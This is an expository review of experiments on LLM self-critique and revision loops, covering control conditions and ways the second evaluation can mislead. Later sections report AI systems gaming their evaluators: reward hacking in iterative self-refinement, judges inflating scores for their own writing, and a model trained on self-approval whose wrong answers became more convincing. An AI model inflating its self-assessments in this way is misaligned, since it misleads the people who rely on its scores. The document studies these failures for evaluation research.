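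The published version of Reflexion retries only if the model marks its answer as wrong. The 1.5B model marked all 300 of its answers as correct, so it never retried, although only 74% of its answers on GSM8K and 46% on MATH-500 were correct. Its accuracy compared well with that of voting with the same compute, but only because that was enough compute for roughly one attempt. Mirzaei added the forced version to test what happens when the model does reflect, and that version did worse than voting in every setting.

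The individual results are less certain than the general pattern. Only two of the ten losses remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for 36 comparisons, and the experiment could easily have missed benefits smaller than 5 or 6 points. A limit of 1,024 tokens per reply also cut off some MATH-500 solutions. Voting can still work when this happens, because only some attempts need to finish. On the 109 questions that every method answered, the 7B model's loss with Self-Refine shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant.

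Mirzaei's main comparison counts only the tokens the model writes, which favours methods that make it reread a lot of text. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) also counts the tokens it reads. Suppose a model can process 2,000 tokens in total and the question takes up 200. A fresh attempt leaves about 1,800 tokens for reasoning, while rereading a 600-token draft leaves about 1,200, so the draft has to be useful enough to make up for the lost reasoning.

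Nguyen and colleagues tested this trade-off mainly on debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, but the difference nearly disappeared when the models had plenty of space. Huang and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where a vote among nine answers scored 88.2% and a debate with nine responses scored 83.0%.

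### Showing the model its earlier attempt

Some evidence also favours revision over independent attempts that use the same number of tokens. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave five open models the same token budget for either a vote among independent attempts or a series of attempts that each built on the earlier ones. The series did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with a series of six attempts and 30.0% with a vote among six.

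Part of this advantage may come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, which could be too short for a hard competition problem. A model working in series can continue unfinished reasoning, while every independent attempt has to start over under the same limit. That would help explain why Qwen3-235B's voting score on the 2024 AIME stayed at 40% to 43% as attempts increased from three to nine. On GPQA's science questions, working in series was usually less than 5 points ahead.

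Sharma and Chopra's prompts asked for improvements without a separate step for writing a critique, so their result suggests that the gain from trying again can be large when a model sees its previous work. It provides no evidence about how much a written explanation would add.

Very small models can do worse when they see the previous work. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested programming models with 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each method then had four new attempts. The models solved 26 cases when they started afresh, but only 8 when the prompt included the failed program. When the prompt also included the result of running that program, they again solved 26.

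That feedback rescued 18 more cases than retrying from the failed program without it. Compared with starting afresh, it made no overall difference, because it only made up for the harm that the failed program had done. An experiment that used only the first control could make an explanation look more valuable than it is to someone who is free to discard the draft.

### A control for essays

Majority voting works only when answers can match. Two good essays about closing a city centre to cars might not share any sentences, so there is no most common essay to select. Mirzaei accepts this limit and suggests that self-criticism may do better on open-ended writing. An essay can improve in many small ways, and the practical alternative to critiquing it may be no better than picking one of several drafts at random.

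For essays, rewriting without a critique can replace voting. The researcher gives the model the same draft and the same number of tokens, but asks only for a better version. Readers then compare this version with the critique-guided one without knowing which is which. If they prefer the critique-guided essay more than half the time, the critique has added something beyond another attempt, though any explanation-like text in the prompt might have done the same.

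Madaan and colleagues tested rewriting without feedback and got their clearest results on making programs faster, because the first outputs and both kinds of rewrite were scored on the same scale. ChatGPT optimised 23.9% of programs at first, 24.8% after rewriting without feedback and 27.5% with Self-Refine. Retrying accounts for about a quarter of the gain, a much smaller share than on Omni-MATH, but the total gain was only 3.6 points.

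Self-Refine beat four fresh attempts when people compared its output with all four. This was a demanding test, because an output no better than the others would come top only about one time in five. However, the test did not give both methods equal compute. Four rounds of Self-Refine can require nine calls to the model, including those that write feedback, compared with four calls for the fresh attempts.

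A fair comparison also requires a first prompt that states the whole task. In a task that required a text to include up to 30 given concepts, Huang and colleagues noticed that the original prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them, while the feedback step identified the missing ones. With the original prompts, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts before Self-Refine and 61.1% after it. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% in a single attempt, and Self-Refine reduced this to 75.1%.

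This weakens the case that the loop works especially well on tasks where the model can check its draft against the prompt, because at least some of the gain on this task came from an instruction that the first prompt should have contained. In Dewri's experiment with scientific claims, adding the descriptions of possible faults to the ordinary prompt also produced half of the eventual gain before any revision. In the essay example, the model might have included the figures on air quality and shop takings in its first draft if the student had asked for evidence.

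## How much of the gain comes from what the explanation says

Researchers measure the content effect by keeping the draft and the request for a rewrite the same and altering the explanation.

There are five main ways to test how much of the gain comes from what the explanation says. Suppose the real critique of a student's essay is that it lacks evidence and ends abruptly. The researcher could instead give the model a generic instruction that the essay needs work, or a length-matched placebo made up of remarks about what essays are for. A swapped explanation would be a genuine critique of someone else's essay, perhaps one about school uniforms. A deliberately wrong explanation would be that the essay has too many statistics. The researcher could also keep the real critique but delete one reason, such as the lack of evidence.

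### Two early comparisons

Madaan and colleagues compared specific feedback, generic feedback and no feedback in their Self-Refine study. For a slow program, specific feedback might be to avoid repeating a calculation inside a loop, while generic feedback might be to make the program more efficient. They used ChatGPT for the first two tasks in the table and GPT-3.5 for the third.

| Task | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
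|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

Specific feedback did best on every task. On acronyms, however, generic feedback produced 6 of the 8.4 points that specific feedback gained over no feedback, and on program speed it produced a little under half of the gain. The zero for reversing sentiment without feedback is odd, since even aimless rewriting should sometimes succeed. Perhaps the model lost track of the task when no feedback restated it. Specific feedback also tends to be longer than generic feedback, so its scores may partly reflect length.

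Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made a simpler comparison in *Constitutional AI*, which describes how Anthropic trained a model to give less harmful answers. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle, and revised it. In the control, the model revised its answer without a critique. A separate model then scored the revisions for harmlessness. Critiques improved the scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The revision request already included an instruction to remove harmful content, so a large model may have needed no further guidance.

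Bai and colleagues also read some of the critiques written by their largest model (52 billion parameters). Some were reasonable, but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step anyway, partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. It could do that only if the critiques were faithful, and a drop in harmfulness does not show that they were.

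### Generic instructions

A generic instruction gives the model another attempt and usually states that the last one failed. It leaves out the details of the fault, but it is also shorter and plainer than a real critique. A difference in results between the two could therefore come from the details, the extra text, or both.

*Feedback Makes Perfect*, a study of translation into temporal logic, used a bare retry message as its control. Qwen2.5-3B translated 44.0% of the requirements correctly with specific corrections and 17.5% with the bare message. Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model, translated 99.5% and 89.9% correctly. In the main experiment, these models had scored 17.6% and 88.6% on a single attempt, which suggests that the bare message helped very little, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of requirements. The gaps between specific corrections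 and the bare message seem too large for extra length to explain.

One requirement was that a projector room's blackout blind stay closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote a formula that required the blind to be closed for at least one moment in that time. After a correction explaining that a single moment was not enough, the model replaced the operator for "at some point" with the one for "throughout".

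Other parts of the system found this mistake for the translating model. One component turned the formula back into English without seeing the original requirement, other models compared the two, and a simulated user wrote the correction. Some requirements in the main experiment also lacked a necessary detail, such as a time limit, which the simulated user could supply. The study is good evidence that accurate outside corrections help, but a model criticising its own essay has no such source of information.

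### Placebos of the same length

A length-matched placebo also removes most differences in layout if the researcher designs it well. İşcan used one in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, the study of small programming models on 290 cases in which earlier programs had all failed. The real feedback listed up to six tests the program had failed, with their inputs and expected outputs. The placebo listed the same number of general remarks about programming requirements. Both prompts contained the failed program and an instruction to write a different solution, and they averaged 1,483 and 1,476 characters. A case counted as solved if one of four new programs passed both the visible tests and a further set that never appeared in the prompt.

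| What the prompt added to the task | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Notice of failure only | 23 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |
| Failed program and placebo | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The models solved 22 cases only with the failed tests and 7 only with the placebo (p = 0.004). The placebo was hardly better than showing the failed program alone, so most of what the feedback added here came from its content. Showing the failed tests without the program did worse than a fresh start, so the value of the tests depended on what else was in the prompt.

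İşcan did not match the two lists for vocabulary or amount of numerical detail. Lines of inputs and outputs look more like programming than general remarks do, and this might help a small model even if the values were irrelevant. Failed tests from a different problem would have been a useful control. İşcan also tried the comparison on 60 further cases, and the model solved 3 only with the placebo and 1 only with the real tests. These four cases do not support the main result, but they are too few to overturn it.

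### Swapped explanations

A swapped explanation is real feedback written for another item, so it has the style and detail of real feedback. But many essays lack evidence, so a critique of one student's essay might fit another's quite well, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect of content. A critique that does not fit can also make the rewrite worse. The gap between real and swapped critiques would then include that harm, so the researcher also needs a condition with no explanation or with a neutral placebo.

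Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, included such a baseline. They had a model revise its own code for ten rounds, until it settled on a program that ran but failed some hidden tests. The model then either continued alone or received one of several kinds of feedback. They used two bugs from real software, one in a function that writes file sizes in readable units and the other in a function that interprets patterns for matching file names. The table shows the percentage of hidden tests passed, averaged over five starting programs for each bug.

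| Feedback | File sizes | File-name patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model continued alone) | 14.3 | 40.0 |
| Generic | 14.3 | 40.0 |
| Mismatched | 13.7 | 40.0 |
| Report of the error | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| Diagnosis of the root cause | not tested | 100.0 |

Generic feedback led the model to change its code substantially, but the new code passed no more tests than the old. Mismatched feedback did no better, so detailed criticism alone does not explain the gains. For the file-name bug, error reports helped with some starting programs but not others, and the average gain could easily have been chance. When given the diagnosis, the model fixed the program all five times.

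These results demonstrate that targeted feedback can work more than they estimate how often it does. Wu and colleagues chose the two bugs after exploratory screening, partly because they offered an informative contrast between kinds of feedback, so a large contrast in the results is less surprising. The diagnosis also came from outside the loop, after the model had failed for ten rounds to find the fault itself.

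### Learned error patterns and the two-gate rule

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested both a placebo and a swapped explanation and got a less encouraging result. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 tasks that such models seldom solve. A separate controller, which had learned common error patterns, wrote a prompt about what had gone wrong. It continued to learn during the experiment, and the baseline was a copy that had stopped learning. The placebo kept the prompt's layout but removed the information about the error, while the swapped version used error information from another task.

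İşcan set a two-gate rule in advance. To pass the signal gate, the learned prompts had to solve at least three more tasks than the baseline. To pass the content gate, they had to solve at least five more than either the placebo or the swapped version. If they passed only the signal gate, the method might work, but nobody could attribute its success to the error content. A comparison with the baseline alone could not have shown whether that content mattered.

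With four attempts per task, the model solved 10 tasks with the learned prompts, 12 with the placebo, 8 with the swapped version and 7 with the baseline. The learned prompts narrowly passed the signal gate but failed the content gate, and their three-task lead over the baseline could easily be chance. "Solved" here means passing the visible tests, because İşcan planned to run the hidden ones only if the method passed both gates.

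İşcan then trained the model on the error content, in case a prompt was the wrong way to convey it. İşcan trained one version on 1,964 real pairings of tasks and errors, and another on the same material with the pairings scrambled. The version trained on real pairings solved 8 tasks, the same number as the untrained model, and the version trained on scrambled pairings solved 10.

The experiment did not detect a difference between the real content and the placebo, but that does not show they are equally good. To show equivalence, İşcan would have had to choose a difference small enough to ignore and collect enough data to rule out anything larger, which he did not do. The comparison between 10 and 12 depends on the six to eight tasks that one kind of prompt solved and the other did not. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with real content solving anywhere from six or seven fewer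 tasks than the placebo to three or four more. That counts against a gain of five tasks or more, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. In the larger one, much of the advantage of failed tests over the placebo came from models other than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which solved 9 of its 71 cases with failed tests and 6 with the placebo. In a follow-up on 69 cases where the failed program had already passed at least a third of the visible tests, failed tests led to 6 more solved cases than a fresh start but only 1 more than a placebo. All the models in both studies had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and may be too weak to make much use of an accurate explanation, so neither study is a good guide to what a leading model would do.

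İşcan also found during a pilot that the first version of the placebo removed too much. It left out the task itself as well as the error information, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it.

### Deliberately wrong explanations

A wrong explanation can match the real one in both topic and form. If it helps just as much, the gain probably doesn't come from the explanation's accuracy. But an explanation that is wrong in one respect can still contain useful information in another.

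Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this on a loop that rewrites prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started with a short prompt, such as an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question, and used it to answer three questions. It then received its answers alongside the correct ones, explained first how the answers should change and then how the prompt should change to achieve that, and rewrote the prompt. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the final prompt on new questions.

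The experiments used three sets of problems: GPQA's science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. In one condition, the model saw wrong answers in place of the correct ones: the next option along in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies, and a number up to 10 away from the right one in arithmetic. It was therefore explaining how to reach wrong answers. In another condition, it saw no reference answers.

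Optimisation with correct answers improved accuracy on all three sets. Melcer and colleagues found no statistically significant loss on any set when the answers were wrong. Missing answers caused a significant loss on Web of Lies (p = 0.0022 when the model rewrote the prompt directly and p < 0.0001 when it wrote intermediate explanations), but not on the other two sets.

Finding no loss is stronger evidence when there are more runs. The researchers ran each setting 30 times in a naive version, which accepted every new prompt. They ran each setting only 5 times in a validated version, which wrote three candidate prompts per round, tested them on separate questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current prompt. If there were a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), each naive comparison would have a 79% chance of detecting it (its statistical power), and each validated comparison a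 12% chance. The validated comparisons therefore provide almost no evidence against a large loss. The naive comparisons are more convincing, but they too could have missed a moderate loss.

Melcer and colleagues think these results are most likely due to the loop mostly adding general advice to the prompt. It might tell the model to reason step by step, keep within the length limit, or avoid answering "unknown" too readily. A model can come up with such advice without learning the right answer to any question. On GPQA and arithmetic, asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions or answers also raised accuracy significantly. Feedback produced better prompts than this request did on arithmetic, and on Web of Lies in the naive runs.

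Wrong answers may have helped on Web of Lies by correctly suggesting that the model should answer "unknown" less often, since a random answer to one of these puzzles will often be a definite yes or no. The model would not have had this hint without reference answers. If this is right, the wrong answers still carried useful information, and comparing them only with correct answers would understate how much the feedback contributed.

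The researchers also tested whether writing out the explanations helped. In a shorter version of the loop, the model saw its answers and the correct ones, then rewrote the prompt without writing an explanation first. The full version did significantly better only on Web of Lies, in the naive runs. On arithmetic, the shorter version may have been slightly better, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Much of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the results, and the explanations seem to have added little.

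### Removing one reason

Deleting one reason while keeping the rest of the explanation can show which part of a critique mattered, but it can also miss a reason that mattered. If one sentence of a critique is a request for evidence and another is a request for figures on air quality, deleting either may change nothing, because the other leads to the same revision. Testing each reason alone as well as deleting it helps catch such cases.

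Melcer and colleagues took an unusually successful prompt for Web of Lies, which had eight main sections, and tested it without each section in turn and with each section alone. The third section stood out. It was an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always have definite answers.

That reason is false, because in some of the puzzles nobody can work out whether a certain person is telling the truth, and "unknown" is correct. Such puzzles are uncommon, though, and the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown", so nearly banning that answer raised its score. The researchers traced the section to a round in which another model acted as critic. The critic had firmly classified three people in a puzzle as telling the truth, although one person's status could not be determined.

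When the feedback came from the true answers, the loop typically produced milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model often followed this advice only partly and gave up early. This example is a single prompt, which the researchers chose because it had done well, so it doesn't show how often false critiques help. It does show that a critique's content can be false and still be important to the gain.

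### Whether rewrites do what the critique asks

An easy first check is whether the rewrite follows the critique. If the critique asks for evidence and the rewrite adds none, that advice probably did not produce the higher grade. When the rewrite does add evidence, the model might have added it anyway, so a better test is to compare how often rewrites add evidence with and without the critique.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied how well models use feedback that is nearly as good as possible. A model answered a question and, if it was wrong, received feedback and tried again, for up to ten attempts in total. In the simplest condition, the model learned only that its answer was wrong. In a second, it wrote its own feedback after seeing the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. In a third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with the same information.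 The researchers masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

With detailed feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Even the self-written feedback in this study contained outside information, so these results don't show what a model could achieve by criticising its work unaided.

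No model reached its target accuracy, which is what it would have scored if it had used all of the feedback successfully. The best models remained 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the remaining errors for two versions of Claude 3.7. Depending on the version and the task, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to feedback resistance, meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to incorporate it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

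"Resistance" may be the wrong word for some of these failures, because a student can accept that a calculation is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. But Jiang and colleagues also found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions after being told they were wrong. Choosing a different letter takes no special ability, so this looks more like a failure to respond to feedback. Discarding answers that had already failed improved the scores, though not enough to reach the target. The researchers found no clear link between the problem and the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject, or the number of reasoning steps required.

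In a similar case from the temporal-logic study, Qwen2.5-3B had to translate an instruction for a robot to stay still, collect food, deliver it within two minutes of pickup, and keep below a speed limit. By the fourth round it had the first requirement right. It then produced the same formula in every round up to the tenth, although each correction restated the three missing requirements. The smallest model in the study, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved only from 6.8% to 7.8% with corrections.

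*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports other ways a revision can fail. Some revisions did not address all of the feedback, and some models resubmitted the same attempt. Other revisions addressed every criticism but broke a requirement that the earlier version had met. In the essay example, adding the missing figures might push the essay over the word limit.

Yen and colleagues also found that the ability to use feedback differs from the ability to solve problems without it. On 40 programming tasks, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart when each had five independent attempts. When they had five successive attempts and saw details of the failed tests after each failure, the gap grew to 51.7 points. On a test of following complex instructions, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. The effect of an explanation's content, if measured with one model on one task,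 may therefore be much larger or smaller with another model or task.

### When the content matters

What the explanation says seems to matter most when it tells the model something useful that the model would not have worked out itself. The largest effects came when the source of the feedback knew something the rewriting model did not: what a requirement was supposed to mean, which tests a program had failed, what had caused a bug, or what the correct answer was. Very weak models often cannot use this information. Strong models may gain little from advice to do what they would have done anyway, which would explain why critiques made no noticeable difference to the large models in Constitutional AI.

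The evidence is weaker for a model's unaided critiques of its own work. Specific feedback beat generic feedback in Self-Refine, but only by 1.5 and 2.4 points on two of the three tasks. Self-feedback also added a few points in the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, which had no placebo. None of the experiments with a length-matched placebo or a swapped explanation tested such critiques.

The complaint that the student's essay lacks evidence might not have much effect either. Adding evidence is an obvious improvement, so a capable model might do it when asked only for a better version. A tutor's comment that the essay ignores disabled drivers, who may have no other way into the city centre, is more likely to change what the model writes.

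## How the second evaluation can mislead

The student's rewrite got a 7, but a higher grade doesn't always mean a better essay. The judge may have graded the first draft too low by chance, or read the critique before grading the rewrite. It may also give higher grades to its own writing, or the rewrite may have features the judge scores highly without being any better. Any of these can make the grade rise from draft to rewrite even when the critique is false.

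### Rewriting only the low-scoring essays

Suppose a school has a judge grade a large batch of essays and sends back every essay that gets less than 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every essay truly merits a 6, and that the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of the essays will get less than 5 through bad luck alone. Their average first grade will be:

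6 − φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 6 − 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 4.5

Here φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve one standard deviation from its centre, and 1 − Φ(1) is the share of the area under the curve beyond that point. If the judge grades the same essays again, unchanged, its new errors will average zero and the grades will average about 6. The school will see a "gain" of about 1.5 points, an effect called regression to the mean.

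Real essays differ in merit, so some deserve their low grades. If true merit also varied around 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the essays below 5 would average about 4.2 at first and 5.1 on regrading, which is still a false gain of 0.9 points.

Regrading unchanged essays alongside the rewrites controls for this false gain. If the rewrites in the first example averaged 6.4, their grades would have risen by 1.9 points, but the real gain would be only 0.4. A retry or placebo group also works if it comes from the same low-scoring essays, because the false gain then appears in every group and subtracting one group's gain from another's removes it.

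Regrading an unchanged text is less informative if the judge gives it the same grade every time. In *MITRA-Swarm*, a study of translation from Sanskrit, Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026) had a judge rescore 1,000 unchanged translations, and 996 scores stayed the same. They had not selected translations with low scores, and the system could reuse saved judgements. A judge this consistent can still underrate an essay because of a quirk in its wording, and almost any rewrite might remove that quirk. In that case, a better control is to make a few trivial changes before regrading.

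Chance can also inflate the second score when a loop keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite the instructions they used for answering questions. Each round produced four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. The winning version probably owed part of its score to luck. When the loop reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final version's score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

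A loop like this can even record a loss as a gain. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the original by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The loop will accept it only if noise in its favor exceeds that difference. When it does, the noise averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the loop records an average gain of about half a standard deviation. An answer key doesn't prevent this, since Hu and Tang's questions had known answers. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

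### A judge that has read the critique

A judge that has just recommended adding evidence may reward the figures on air quality because they follow its advice, whether or not they strengthen the essay. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how a shared history affects grades. The study used 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 both judged and rewrote each essay for five rounds, and the prompt for each role included one or three earlier rounds. A second copy of the judge graded every version without the history, as did human graders, none of whom saw two versions from the same chain of rewrites.

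With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop graded the rewrites much higher than people did, and people thought the last round had made the essays worse. A copy of the judge that wasn't given the history stayed close to the human grades. Since both judges used the same model and rubric, the history probably caused the inflation. GPT-4's grades were less inflated, and the human grades for its later versions were rising.

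Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a system raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. They also found that the inflation depended on whether the judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds. When the numbers differed, the gap between the judge's grades and people's was no longer statistically significant, even if the judge saw three rounds. So reading earlier critiques may not be enough to inflate grades, although with only 23 starting essays, they could have missed a smaller effect. They suspect that a shared history leads the judge and author to misread the rubric in the same way.

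The earlier grade in the history might influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that prior scores compromise a judge's independence. Knowing that the text is a revision might also influence the judge. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested this by having a model polish an answer and then judging the result with and without its revision history. *BiasScope* (2026) describes the same bias when the judge sees only a label, such as a note that experts have polished the text.

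The control is to grade the rewrite in a new conversation that leaves out the critique, the first grade and any sign that the essay is a revision. The judge still needs the assignment and the rubric. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to respect. The answers ended up worse than they started, both on following instructions and on answering questions. Instruction following also got worse when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints.

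### A judge that favours its own writing

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran ten rounds of refinement with six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. Its first translation reversed the change, so that healthy rats developed diabetes, and the error was still there after two refinements. A human rater scored the three versions −11, −12 and −11, where 0 is perfect, while GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to 0.

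As GPT-4 refined 50 of its translations from Yoruba, the average gap between its scores and the human rater's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale, while the human scores showed no measurable improvement. Xu and colleagues call this gap self-bias, but it could also arise if GPT-4 were a poor judge of anyone's translations from Yoruba. Some of the growth may also be the winner's curse, because the refinement loop accepted a new version only if GPT-4's own score rose, which favors versions it overrated by chance.

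Self-preference, more narrowly, means that a judge rates its own model's writing higher than equally good writing from elsewhere. Researchers have tried several ways to separate this from real differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models. The panel chose Qwen2.5-72B's answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, less often than the panel did, so the gap between its rate and Llama's 50.0% is not evidence that Qwen favored itself.

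Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a bad answer because it is unsure, whoever wrote it, so they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and compared the votes. On a set of reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of voting for a wrong answer was 33.5% when the answer was its own and about 41% when it was another model's. Gemma 2 9B, however, favoured itself by 23 points on a set of general requests. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the reported results lost statistical significance.

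Judges can also be biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the judge made it both times. Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers and 3 showed little bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43% from pairs in which neither answer was its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. This method probably can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own writing from a preference for a style it happens to use.

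The result also depends on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. The table shows three measures for four of the judges.

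| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked its answer | Points higher than other judges scored its answer (out of 5) | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra seems harsh on itself by one measure but biased in its own favour by another, because a strict judge can give its own answer a low score and still rank it above nearly all the others. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself above its competitors, but the panel as a whole also put its answers first. Ranks are the most useful of the three measures here because they aren't affected by how strictly each judge scores. But they don't establish which judges were right, because the doctors' review was incomplete.

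Hiding the authors' names barely helps, since showing them reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. The judges may be responding to style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

Self-preference matters for the loop if it raises s1 more than s0. If the same model wrote both versions of the essay, a constant bias would raise both grades and leave the difference unchanged. If a person wrote the first draft, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment, the bias would raise only the rewrite's grade. Self-preference is therefore a bigger worry for tools that revise people's work.

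The Sanskrit study gives a reason not to assume that the bias stays constant. Gemma models wrote the translations, and a Gemma judge inside the system scored them to decide which needed more work. GPT-4o mini scored the finished translations separately. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested 12 versions of the system, and the Gemma judge scored every version higher than GPT-4o mini did, by 1.9 to 6.8 points out of 100. The gap was 2.84 points for the basic version and 5.65 for a version with self-refinement. GPT-4o mini's average rose only from 85.27 to 85.39 with self-refinement, less than the researchers expected identical runs to differ, while the Gemma judge's average rose by about 2.9 points.

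Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the gap to self-preference, but the Gemma judge may simply be more lenient. They didn't test the judge on translations from an unrelated model. Selection may also have contributed, because the largest gap came from a version that generated five translations and kept one, presumably the one the Gemma judge scored highest. Whatever the cause, the judge inside the system was a poor guide to how much refinement had helped.

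### Rewrites that exploit the judge's tastes

A rewrite can earn a better grade by becoming longer or more confident. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.31 places higher, even after they accounted for which model wrote it. Longer answers may sometimes be better, but a model that learns to write more could raise its grade without adding anything useful.

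Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that training a model on a judge's approval can raise approval without improving accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained to produce more of the kind it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers had become more convincing, and even a panel of models from three families, which accepted an answer only if all three approved, passed 55% of them.

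Training applies far more optimization pressure than a few rewrites of an essay. Zhou also chose an answer format that suppressed reasoning, to keep accuracy low. The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the possible error is smaller when a model is usually right. With step-by-step reasoning and a starting accuracy of 84%, the judge overstated accuracy by about 9 points. But Zhou found similar errors without training, when the system selected the best of several answers, so a loop that keeps the rewrite the judge rates highest could have the same problem.

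When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing another, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. Essays have no single right answer, but a judge could list what a good essay on the topic should contain before reading either version. Another control is a rewrite that changes only the length, tone and layout. If it raises the grade as much as the real rewrite does, the judge is probably rewarding presentation.

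### Real improvements that the judge misses

A judge's preference for style can also hide a real improvement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, started with good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model insert errors, such as swapping a cause with its effect. Two models then revised the faulty answers, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without feedback.

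The feedback helped both models. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with it and 86.3% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. Vaguer feedback helped less in a smaller test, where Gemini fixed 92.8% when the feedback identified the problem without giving the solution, and 89.7% when Gemini was told only that something was wrong.

Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it preferred the version without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version with feedback 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. This preference could be correct, because both versions usually fixed the error and the one without feedback might have been better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore examined the 205 cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the error. The judge chose that version in just 54.6% of them. It did better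 on Qwen's revisions, at 80.9%, perhaps because the errors Qwen failed to fix were easier for a stronger model to spot.

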